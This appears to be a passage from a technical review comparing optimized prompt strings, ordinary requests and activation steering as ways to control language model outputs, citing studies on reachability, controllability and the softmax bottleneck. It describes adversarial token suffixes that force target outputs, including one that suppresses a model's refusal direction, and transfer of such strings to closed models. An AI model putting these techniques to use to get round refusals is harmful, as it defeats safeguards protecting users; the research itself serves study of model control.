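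The way a model scores tokens suggests why a token's rank without a prompt may not show how reachable it is. A token's score is the dot product of its own row of numbers with the last activation, so whether a prompt can put the token on top depends on where prompts can move that activation. Suppose tokens P, Q and R have the rows (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation starts at (4, −1). Their scores are then 4, 2 and −1. A prompt that moves the activation to (1, 2) changes the scores to 1, 0.5 and 2, which puts R on top. Q started well ahead of R, but it can overtake P only if a prompt makes the first coordinate negative, which may be much harder.

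Prior likelihood still matters on a larger scale, since the search on Falcon-7b reached 89% of the most likely tokens but only 46% of random ones. The random targets were drawn from 65,000 tokens, so fewer than one of the 616 would be expected to rank among the 75 most likely for its passage. The flat relationship therefore covers only differences among very unlikely tokens, and it leaves out the 54% of random targets that the search never reached.

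### Reaching a whole sentence

Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of more than one token to future work. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tried to make four chat models write complete texts, including 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 opening sentences from corporate emails. For each text, they optimized a 20-token string over 1,000 rounds and counted a success if the model's reply contained the target text word for word.

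| Model | Wikipedia | Headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The success rate fell sharply as the target text got longer. On Vicuna-7B it was 91% for texts of up to ten tokens and below 20% for texts of more than 22, and on LLaMA2-7B it fell from 71% to below 10%. A constant error rate per token can't explain such a steep fall. If each token had a 99% chance of being right, a ten-token text would succeed 90% of the time and a 25-token text 78%. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply, because every later token also depends on what the model has already written. This fits Yu and colleagues' theorem that a prompt of limited length loses its influence as the answer grows.

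Lengthening the optimized string from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines.

When the targets were strings of random tokens, fewer than 3% of the searches succeeded. Nearly all random targets longer than the prompt are unreachable because there are far fewer possible prompts than targets. This limit doesn't apply to shorter targets, so a low success rate on those must come from the model or the search. A prompt has to specify much less to produce an English sentence, since the model can predict many of the words without the prompt.

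Other prompts could probably have produced some of the sentences that the search missed. Cherepanova and Zou also simply asked the models to repeat each sentence, which they included in the prompt. On Vicuna-7B, the average loss per token for Wikipedia sentences was 0.09 after this request, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 91% per token, and 0.26 after the optimized strings. On LLaMA2-7B, the loss was higher after the request (1.9) than after the strings (0.60), perhaps because that model tends to open with a polite phrase before repeating the sentence.

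The strings that worked were also fragile. Removing or replacing a single token made over 70% of them fail, and removing the punctuation from strings for the LLaMA2 models made 97% fail. A working string therefore proves only that one exact text can produce the output. It doesn't prove that the string will still work if chat software puts even a short hidden instruction in front of it.

### Searches on newer models

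These models all date from 2023. Melamed and colleagues ran searches on 17 more recent or smaller open models with up to 3 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. They didn't aim at a fixed text. For each of 1,200 ordinary prompts, they looked for a string after which the model would write much the same replies. They sampled replies to the ordinary prompt and computed

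average of [ ln P(reply | ordinary prompt) − ln P(reply | string) ]

The result is zero if the string has exactly the same effect as the prompt. Melamed and colleagues kept the strings that scored 10 or less after at most 500 rounds. Among the base models (those without instruction tuning), they kept 96% of the strings with Gemma-2-2B, 74% with Llama 3.2 1B, and 44% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. It raised the rate to 90% for the Qwen model and lowered it to 64% for the Llama model.

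A score of 10 is a loose standard, because it means a typical reply is about 22,000 times less likely after the string than after the ordinary prompt. In a 100-token reply, though, each token is only about 10% less likely on average.

In Akar's experiments, suffixes that targeted a fixed German opening sentence made Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 model, answer in German for 83% of prompts, compared with 37% for the older Gemma-2-2B. So there is no sign that small models have become harder to control in this way.

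None of these studies tested a leading model of 2026. Computing a gradient requires the weights, which the developers of most such models don't release, so an outsider can only optimize a string on an open model and try it on the closed one. Akar's German suffixes transferred unevenly even between open models. A suffix optimized over 20 prompts on Gemma-2-2B worked for 5% of those prompts on the larger Gemma-2-9B. In the variant where a larger model rewrote the suffix partway through optimization, the final suffix worked on Gemma-2-9B for all 30 test prompts.

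### What the strings do inside a model

An optimized string and an ordinary prompt can lead to the same output. Researchers have compared the model's intermediate activations for the two inputs to see whether it produces that output in the same way.

Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, used human-written phrases, five-token AutoPrompt strings and soft prompts to have two small models complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. On the larger model, OPT-1.3b, the human phrases gave the right answer 29% of the time and the AutoPrompt strings 46%. They also recorded which units of the feed-forward layers were active. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds.

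On OPT-1.3b, pairs of human phrases that shared more units also tended to share more answers, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation was only 0.13 when a human phrase was paired with an AutoPrompt string. So one can't infer from different activations that two prompts will give different answers.

Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. Melamed and colleagues tested a similar idea. They first trained simple classifiers to distinguish optimized strings from ordinary prompts by the activation at the last token, and these were highly accurate even when they used only a few of the activation's coordinates. They then set the coordinates that best separated the two groups to zero. If the optimized strings depended on a separate pathway, this should have disrupted them more than ordinary prompts, but in most layers it affected both about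 equally. The activations do differ, but the difference may have little to do with how the strings produce their effect.

They also translated the last activation at every layer into next-token probabilities. This method is rough because the output layer is designed for activations from the final layer. In the instruction-tuned models, the predictions from the string and the ordinary prompt were similar at first, diverged in the middle layers, and converged sharply in the last few. This convergence agrees with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that the gap between prompted and steered activations narrows in later layers. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where two prompts with nearly the same effect may differ most.

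Some evidence suggests that optimized strings and steering move activations along the same directions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a suffix optimized to prevent refusals suppresses the direction that controls refusal, while random suffixes don't suppress it in the same way. Akar's German suffixes also moved activations in a direction that worked as a steering vector by itself. These results are compatible with the large differences elsewhere, because an activation can match a steered one along the steering vector and still differ in every other direction.

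### A limit at the output layer

Prompts, soft prompts, prefixes and steering all act on a model before its output layer, so they share that layer's limits. Llama 3.2 1B computes 128,256 token scores from an activation of 2,048 numbers. The scores can't vary independently, because each is a fixed linear function of the same 2,048 numbers. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. No activation can produce certain probability distributions over the vocabulary or certain rankings of the tokens. With four tokens and two coordinates, for example, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

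A token can even be unable to come first. Suppose four tokens have the rows

A = (2, 0), B = (−1, 2), C = (−1, −2), D = (0, 0)

D's row is the average of the other three rows, so its score is always the average of their scores. For the activation (1, 1), the scores are 2 for A, 1 for B, −3 for C and 0 for D. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so D never has the single highest score. A model that samples its tokens could still produce D, but with a probability of at most 25%. If the output layer adds no separate constant to each score, any token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows can also never have the single highest score. Removing this limit requires changing the output layer, which fine-tuning can do.

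*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) checks how often such tokens occur. For each token, the program starts with an activation equal to the token's own row. If another token scores higher, the program reflects the activation across the boundary where the two scores are equal and checks again. For most tokens, this soon finds an activation that gives the token the highest score. For the rest, linear programming, an exact method, either finds one or proves that none exists within a generous range. Unlike a failed search for a prompt, a failure here is therefore conclusive within that range.

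Grivas and colleagues found no such tokens in 7 language models. They found some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare or garbled vocabulary entries. The models had activations of 256 to 1,024 numbers. Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies but also longer activations, which make it harder for the other rows to surround a token's row. So the bottleneck probably doesn't explain many of the random tokens that Bhargava and colleagues failed to reach on Falcon-7b, though Grivas and colleagues didn't test that model.

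The test also accepts any activation, including ones that no prompt produces. A token might therefore pass even if no prompt can make it the top-ranked token and only steering or a similar intervention could.

### From one token to a sustained behavior

The high success rates for single tokens were measured with a different string allowed for each passage and target. A useful prompt has to produce a behavior, such as answering in German, throughout a whole reply and for many questions, and control over the next token doesn't guarantee either.

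Starting a behavior can be enough if the model then continues it without further prompting, as it probably does once a reply has begun in German. Reproducing an exact text is harder, because the model may have several good ways to continue at each word and only one matches the text. Success also depends on what the model is already likely to write. Cherepanova and Zou searched for strings that elicit 60 statements about the Harry Potter books. They found strings for 66% of the statements on LLaMA2-7B, but for only 36% on a version that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget the books.

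Akar's experiments with a single suffix for many questions are better evidence about sustained behavior than any success rate for single tokens. After optimization on 20 prompts, one suffix made Llama-3.2-3B answer 97% of 30 new prompts in German, and another made Qwen3-1.7B do so for 80%. But both models already knew German and could keep writing it once they had started. If a model tends to drop a behavior after a few words, the ease of producing single tokens is weak evidence that some short string would sustain that behavior.

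## Which outputs ordinary requests can produce

Most users ask in ordinary language for what they want, such as a less formal reply, rather than running a program to find a senseless string. If the reply isn't what they wanted, they say so and ask again. Cheng and colleagues built GenCtrl to estimate which results such requests can achieve. The tester chooses a family of requests, a source of conversation openings and a way to score replies. GenCtrl then runs many sample conversations and records the scores, using only black-box access to the model.

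### Estimating the range from one opening

GenCtrl accepts scores within a tolerance of the target, so it divides the scale into bins as wide as that tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a formality score between 0 and 1 falls into one of ten bins. A bin counts as reachable if a randomly drawn request leads to it with at least some minimum probability p.

Suppose p is 0.05. One conversation misses a given reachable bin with a probability of at most 0.95, so m independent conversations all miss it with a probability of at most 0.95ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing any reachable one is at most N times that. To keep this chance below δ, GenCtrl needs

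m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

conversations, and at least N. For N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 103.3, so 104 conversations are enough. The proof assumes nothing about how the model works or how long the conversations are.

Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B. They approximated the true distribution of scores with 10,000 replies, then repeated the estimate 200 times. Samples of 104 included every reachable bin at least 95% of the time, as guaranteed, and samples of about 40 would have been enough.

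The estimate can overstate what is reachable near any observed score, since a single reply at 0.30 marks everything from 0.20 to 0.40 as reachable. But it can easily miss rare results. If one request in a hundred reaches a bin, there is a 35% chance that none of the 104 conversations will reach it.

### Combining many openings

GenCtrl repeats the procedure from many random openings and keeps only the values it finds from every one. This estimates the α-controllable set, the values reachable from at least a share 1 − α of openings. With α = 0.1, a value reachable from fewer than 90% of openings has at most a 0.2% chance of being found from all of 60 random openings. By the paper's formulas, its settings for the formality experiment require about 60 openings with about 210 conversations each, or more than 12,000 conversations in total. Each opening needs more than 104 conversations because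 all 60 estimates have to be right at once.

Keeping only the values reached from every opening also excludes some that belong in the set. A value reachable from 95% of openings should count, but it has only about a 5% chance of being reached from all 60. Cheng and colleagues write that their estimate never leaves out a value that belongs, but that can be true only for values reachable from every opening. A finding that a value is controllable is therefore better supported than a finding that it isn't.

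In their account of the method, Amo Alonso and Pavone instead keep values found from at least 90% of the sampled openings. That avoids the problem, but the original proof no longer applies. With 60 sampled openings, a value reachable from 89% of all openings would pass about half the time.

### Asking for a given formality

In the main experiment, the user asks for a story with a randomly chosen level of formality, such as 30%. A separate neural network scores the reply. If the score misses the target, the model receives a message, built from a fixed template, that says whether the story was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and actual scores. This continues for up to five turns. Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the openings.

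Without examples, none of the three models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) was fully controllable after five turns. All of them tended towards formal text, although the controllable range grew over the conversation. When the first request included five example sentences labeled from 0% to 100% formal, Qwen and Gemma became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM did not. Examples with a single turn helped Qwen and Gemma more than five turns of feedback without examples, but helped SmolLM less.

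The examples gave Qwen something to copy. When asked for 25.65% formality, it started from the example labeled 25%, "Wow I'm so tired", and added a complaint about the weather. The result scored 12%. After one correction, Qwen reached 25.24%.

Feedback often made the models overshoot the target instead of settling on it, more visibly with examples than without. In one conversation, Qwen was supposed to write a text that was 96.31% formal and wrote one that was 99.72% formal. After four corrections, it was still writing variants of "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", all above 99.6%. GenCtrl counts these replies as hits because they are within its tolerance of 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

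Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples. The controllable share of the range kept growing with size, but most of the gain in accuracy came below 4 billion. Even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. Picking a formality at random would miss by 0.33, and always writing at 0.5, whatever the request, would miss by 0.25. The 14B model's replies did become more formal when the user asked for more, but on average they were no closer to the requested formality than if it had always written at 0.5.

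### Numbers, lengths and images

Success on one of the other tasks hardly predicted success on another. With five examples, Qwen3-4B was fully controllable when asked for an even or an odd number, but Gemma3-4B was not, even though it usually gave the kind requested. GenCtrl keeps only values reached from every opening, so failures after a few openings are enough to rule out full controllability. When asked for a string of one to ten characters, Gemma was controllable over 80% of the range.

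The hardest text task was writing a sentence with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters. Gemma was controllable over 61% of the range, SmolLM over 18% and Qwen over 7%. Qwen tended to produce stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. The guarantee is of little use here because a tolerance of 0.1 letters makes 80 bins. Even a model that always followed the request would put only 1.25% of its replies in each bin, well below the 5% needed for a bin to count.

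The best text-to-image model was typically off by 3.5 objects when asked for up to 20. Two models produced images across the full range of color saturation, but the saturation of those images had almost no relation to what was requested.

### What "unreachable" means in these results

In the formality experiment without examples, the first request is always the same sentence with a different percentage. A value is therefore "unreachable" if this sentence and the fixed feedback that follows rarely or never produce it. Without examples, Gemma's controllable range covered barely half the scale after five turns, but five examples extended it to the whole scale. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that the requests for 0% and 100% formality have solutions. They warn that a new set of openings or a new scoring method requires a new test.

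Amo Alonso, who also worked on GenCtrl, and Pavone describe the same result more strongly. They call the other half of Gemma's range "provably-not-reachable" and say that "no admissible sequence of interventions" can get there. They state the sampling bound for every bin, without requiring that the bin have probability at least p. Even if "admissible" covers only that one sentence and its feedback, the experiment can't rule out a rare success.

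They also recommend such certificates to regulators because the certificates hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". The sample-size formula works for any distribution of prompts, but the resulting estimate applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. A regulator who sampled polite requests would learn little about the outputs an attacker could get by searching for token strings.

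### Larger models and human users

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested models up to GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They asked the models to rewrite a text to be, for example, slightly longer and much less formal. Simple formulas scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The error is the straight-line distance between the requested scores and the rewrite's scores.

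Suppose a text scores 0.5 on both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty 0.8 with no change in formality. If the rewrite scores 0.7 on both, the error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22. Most of this error comes from a side effect, the unrequested increase in formality. Chang and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the unrequested change by the total change, here 0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

The median for Llama-3.3-70B was almost the same, 0.72, and no other model did better. Llama's median error was 0.45 and GPT-4.1's was 0.43, compared with 0.77 for random scores. Llama did worse on requests that went against a common pattern (0.54), such as making a text harder to read but less formal, than on requests that followed one (0.40). Larger models came closer to the requested size of change but had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones.

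More detailed prompts also helped with the size of the change, but side effects remained severe. Chang and colleagues then had Llama-3.1-8B write several rewrites of each text and kept the one closest to the target. With four attempts, its median error fell to 0.40, lower than GPT-4.1's with one attempt. So the small model could produce good rewrites from the same prompt, but it rarely did. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, fine-tuning made good rewrites more common and cut the average error from 0.30 to 0.12. Picking the best of 128 attempts from the original model cut it only to 0.21.

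All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the error rates may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

People can also fail to find a prompt that is known to exist. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, generated images from captions, showed each image to a volunteer and asked for a prompt that would reproduce it with the same model. Other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60% of the time. After five tries, the last image was closer to the original than the first in only 62% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Rewriting the volunteer's first prompt without looking at the original image produced more than half as much improvement. A smaller study with language models gave similar results.

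### Prompting and steering in the same test

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and steering vectors on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets have three levels of detail: a broad target might be enthusiasm, a narrower one celebratory emphasis, and an exact one the word "hooray". Another model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 4, for expressing the target, following the user's instruction and fluency. The table shows the harmonic mean of the three grades for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over targets concerning language, personality and sentiment. A harmonic mean is low if any one grade is low.

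| Method | Broad | Narrower | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained steering vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering matched prompting on broad targets but fell far behind on exact ones, even though Xu and colleagues tuned the steering strength on separate questions. A prompt can name the word to include, while a fixed vector pushes every token the same way, which probably suits a general tone better than a word that needs to appear once. For broad language and personality targets, steering with the difference-of-means vector made this model express the concept more strongly than either prompt did. When the other two grades were included, steering's lead shrank for language and disappeared for personality, where the prompt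 with three examples scored the same.

The result also depends on how researchers make the steering vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their steering method, which is trained to imitate prompts, compares favorably with prompting on persona tests and on AxBench, a benchmark that covers a wide range of concepts.

Unlike the formality experiment, neither comparison sets a target intensity. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) set such targets using steering alone. They trained a small network that takes a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and changes a model's activations with adjustable strength. On ten questions, they scored the trait's intensity from 0 to 100 at each strength. They then picked the strengths that should give scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 and tested them on ten new questions. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, the scores were 13, 37, 56 and 81.

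Each of three models had 28 targets across seven traits, of which 14 to 22 lay within the range steering had covered on the first ten questions. On those, the average error was about 5 to 6 points out of 100. These errors aren't directly comparable with the 14B Qwen model's much larger 0.25 out of 1 for formality, because Jin and colleagues averaged 100 replies before computing each error, which lets misses in opposite directions cancel, and left out the targets beyond steering's range.

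They also corrected in advance for how the model usually responds, and software could do the same for prompts. If a request for 30% formality usually produces 60%, the software could send "30%" whenever the user wants 60%. Jin and colleagues didn't test prompts, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test steering, although GenCtrl can treat a steering vector as the input.

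## Whether unreachable activations explain steering's advantage

On some tests steering controls a model better than prompting does, and steered activations almost surely match no prompt. The second fact might explain the first, but so might any of the differences between steering and prompting that have nothing to do with reachability. Mishra and colleagues come close to explaining the advantage by reachability when they write that steering "can succeed by pushing models into internal states" that no prompt can reach. If that is the reason, writing better prompts won't help, because no prompt can produce the activations that steering produces.

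### Three meanings of "off-manifold"

Researchers often say that steering pushes activations "off the manifold", but the phrase has at least three meanings. The term used below for each is in parentheses. Mishra and colleagues mean that no prompt produces the activation ("unreachable"). Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, mean that it is far from the activations a model computes on ordinary text ("off-manifold"). Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, mean that it misses a curve or surface fitted to one family of activations ("off the curve").

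When a search program finds a senseless string, the activations that string produces are reachable, since someone can type it. But Melamed and colleagues found that a simple classifier can tell these activations from those of ordinary prompts. Conversely, adding a steering vector at a billionth of its normal strength produces an activation that is unreachable in exact arithmetic, but that no practical test would distinguish from an ordinary one.

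The fitted curve comes from an experiment in which Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the same bell curve. When the researchers kept the bell curve's spread at 100 and varied its mean from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curved line. Suppose this line were a quarter circle from (1, 0), for a mean of 300, to (0, 1), for a mean of 700. The activation for a mean of 500 would then be about (0.71, 0.71). Ordinary steering moves in a straight line, so its halfway point would be (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.29 away from the curve.

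In the real model, straight-line steering shifted the predictions to a mean of 500 but spread them far too widely. Steering along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. Ordinary text can also take a model off the curve, so prompts can reach some activations that are off it. When a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to one of 700, the predictions soon centered on the new mean but stayed too widely spread for about 300 more tokens.

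### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

As the tiny nudge shows, an activation can be unreachable without changing the model's behavior. Steering vectors that work well and vectors that ruin the output both produce unreachable activations, so unreachability can't explain why some vectors succeed.

The claim is worth testing only in a stronger form. Perhaps effective steering moves a model's activations far from every state a prompt can produce, and the improvement in behavior depends on that distance.

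At least four other differences could give steering an advantage, even if prompts could reproduce every steered activation exactly. One is that the steering strength λ can take any value, so a researcher can try a dozen settings and keep the best. A user can ask for a slightly more formal reply, but wording changes in discrete steps, and the model may overshoot.

Steering also acts on every token with the same force, whereas a prompt's influence tends to fade as the text grows.

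Training may also have taught the model to refuse prompts that ask it to be cruel, whereas a steering vector adds no such request to the text.

Finally, a good vector may be easier to find than a good prompt, since subtracting one average activation from another often produces a good vector.

### Where steering wins and where it loses

Wu, Arora and colleagues (*AxBench*, 2025) gave two Gemma 2 models ordinary instructions and tried to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the replies by steering or prompting. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers. Another model graded each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three grades. For each steering vector, they tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half. For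 prompting, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

Prompting scored 0.89 on average, well above the best steering method, which scored 0.54 by training one vector both to recognize the concept and to produce it. Difference-of-means vectors scored 0.24. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeats the prompting test on the larger model, with prompts averaging 93 tokens, and reports a score of 1.079, close to the 1.075 that Wu and colleagues found. These results suggest that producing unreachable activations is not enough to give steering an advantage, since the vectors that scored below prompting produced them too.

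Steering has improved since then. Vectors from sparse autoencoders had averaged 0.17 on AxBench, compared with 0.62 for LoRA fine-tuning. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought the vectors' scores close to LoRA's by choosing and labeling the features better. Heyman and Vandeputte's steering scored higher than prompting, with 1.12 against 1.08 on the larger Gemma model and 0.87 against 0.73 on the smaller one.

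*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with prompting on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of task. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. The truthfulness score combines the share of true answers with the share of informative ones. The personality and emotion scores measure how strongly the replies express a trait while staying fluent and on topic. These three scores run from 0 to 100, and AxBench scores run from 0 to 2.

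| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference-of-means vector | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Their own vector | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On the other two models, too, their vector beat the prompt on everything except AxBench. But Xenos and colleagues tuned the steering separately for each concept, while the prompt was a short instruction, such as one to focus on working the concept into every reply. On truthfulness, the model did worse with the prompt than with no prompt, so a better prompt was possible. Some of steering's lead probably reflects the greater effort put into tuning it.

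Their vector also beat the difference-of-means vector on every task, although both vectors produce unreachable activations. To make it, they subtract the average activation over all concepts from the average for the target concept. They then keep only the part of the difference along directions in which the target's activations vary more than those of other concepts. To see what this filtering removes, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. This imbalance cut the unfiltered vector's score by 46% and the filtered vector's by only 12%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from a cleaner vector, which has no obvious connection with reachability.

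These scores may also overstate how well steering works. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction-following, and it cites other work in which steering impaired some of a model's abilities.

Steering's advantage is therefore fairly narrow. Well-tuned steering tends to beat simple prompts on broad traits such as personality and emotion, but prompts usually do better when the reply has to contain something specific. Xu and colleagues also found this when the target was an exact word.

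### Whether it helps to leave the natural region

If steering is powerful because it produces unusual activations, making those activations more ordinary should weaken it. Luo and colleagues tried this with a diffusion model, a network that learns what its training data look like by learning to remove noise from them. They trained it on a billion activations from web text. After each steering step, they mixed the steered activation with an equal part of random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result resembled a natural activation but kept much of the added concept.

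With this repair, replies expressed the concept more strongly at the same level of fluency, both for three personality traits and for features from a sparse autoencoder. In one comparison, repaired steering toward an "evil" persona at strength 3 was as fluent as unrepaired steering at strength 2. Diffusion models trained with more computing power imitate natural activations more closely, and they also gave better results when steering toward positive sentiment.

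The repair doesn't make the activations reachable. Each repaired activation still depends on continuous random noise, so in exact arithmetic it almost certainly matches no prompt. The diffusion model also treats every position separately, so activations that look natural individually may not fit together the way those from real text do. The experiment is therefore evidence that being off-manifold does harm, but it doesn't test the effect of being unreachable.

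Other results also indicate that moving activations far from normal harms the output. In AxBench, replies followed the instruction less and less well as steering got stronger, whichever method produced the vector. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that the effect of steering levels off as the strength increases, while repetition gets sharply worse. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model whose layers keep only the strongest components of each activation, which may filter out the unnatural part of what steering adds. Its best score for expressing a concept was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for an ordinary model, and its fluency fell more slowly as the strength increased. However, the two models differ in design, so the filtering may not explain these differences.

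Luo and colleagues found that effective steering still often required a vector at least as long as the activation it was added to. But a longer vector moves the activation further both toward the concept and away from ordinary text. Their repair partly separates these two effects, and the result suggests that steering works because of the move toward the concept.

Detecting steering would not settle whether unreachable activations explain its advantage. Luo and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model could flag unusual activations, and a language model might also learn to report that someone is steering it. Either would show that steering leaves a recognizable trace. But optimized strings, which are prompts, leave one too, so finding a trace doesn't show that an activation is unreachable. Finding a trace also doesn't show that it causes the change in behavior.

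### Steering that has to stay close to a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte's experiments come closer to testing reachability itself. They trained one set of vectors to match a prompt's activations and a second set, of the same form, only to make the desired reply more probable. The second set could therefore lead to any activations. The persona scores are for replies as coherent as those from prompting. The last four rows show how often, in percent, the models followed formatting instructions.

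| Test and model | Prompt | Vectors trained to match activations | Vectors trained only on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| Personas, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 92.5 | 94.4 |
| Personas, Llama-3.1-8B | 95.7 | 96.4 | 82.3 |
| Personas, Qwen2.5-7B | 71.6 | 83.9 | 65.7 |
| Format, Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| Format, Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 61.2 | 68.7 |
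| Format, Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 54.1 | 61.1 |
| Format, Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 |

On AxBench and two of the three persona tests, vectors constrained to stay close to prompted activations did much better than unconstrained vectors. The constrained vectors also beat the prompts they imitated in all five of those comparisons. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that steering outperforms prompting by reaching activations that prompts can't.

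The best evidence on the other side comes from the format instructions, where the unconstrained vectors did better than the constrained ones on all four models, though only barely on Gemma-2-9B. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that a fixed vector can't convey. When Heyman and Vandeputte excluded those instructions, the unconstrained vectors beat prompting on three of the four models.

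But the simplicity of the vectors may explain this better than any benefit of unreachable states. For several types of instruction, training hardly reduced the distance from the prompted activations. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction per layer can't capture the prompt's effect in those cases. Training on the replies avoids that problem, because many different activations can lead to the same reply.

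The training examples may also help explain how vectors trained to imitate prompting can outperform it. For the personas, Heyman and Vandeputte kept only coherent replies in which the prompt had worked, so the vectors learned only from the prompt's successes. On AxBench, the example replies came from a stronger model. In both tests, the researchers could also adjust the overall strength of the steering afterwards, which they couldn't do with a prompt.

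### Evidence for the other explanations

Xenos and colleagues tested whether control lasts over 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B about five concepts. They measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on concept. It fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, an instruction that stays at the start of the conversation, and from 93% to 80% with their steering vector. Steering's lead therefore grew from two points to nine, as one would expect if the prompt's influence faded. If the prompt couldn't reach the right states, steering should have had a clear lead from the first turn. Repeating the instruction every few turns would be an easy way to check whether fading explains the gap.

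Steering every token can also make replies worse. In the same conversations, the share for difference-of-means steering fell from 36% to 10% as the replies got stuck in repetition. Heyman and Vandeputte found that varying the strength from token to token, as a prompt naturally does, raised the persona score from 50 to 75 for single-layer steering on Llama-3.1-8B.

There is less evidence about resistance. In the persona tests, prompting scored lowest on Qwen2.5-7B, where steering had its largest lead. One of the three personas was "evil", so refusals may have lowered prompting's score, but the averages can't show whether they did.

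Steering and prompting can also reinforce each other. Gemma-2-9B followed the format instructions 86% of the time when the prompt contained them and 66% of the time with one kind of single-layer steering alone. With both, it followed them 93% of the time.

### Steering and examples on one scale

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formula for such combinations. The researchers used five personas, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, with 1,000 statements for each, and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether each statement was something it would say. They placed up to 128 examples before the question, each showing another statement and the answer that fit the persona. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona with a difference-of-means vector, and recorded the probability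 the model gave to the answer that fit the persona.

If p is that probability, N the number of examples and m the steering strength, their formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The left side is the log odds of the persona's answer, and the right side adds the effects of steering and examples to b, which reflects the model's starting tendency. The numbers a and γ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and α makes each further example count for less.

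Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the right side is 2m − 6 + √N. Without steering, the persona's answer becomes more likely than the other one after 36 examples. With m = 1 it takes 16 examples, and with m = −1 it takes 64. Steering can therefore replace some of the examples. Steering strength is also easier to adjust finely, because the first example raises the log odds by 1, while steering can raise them by 0.1.

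Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula's four constants to the results at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

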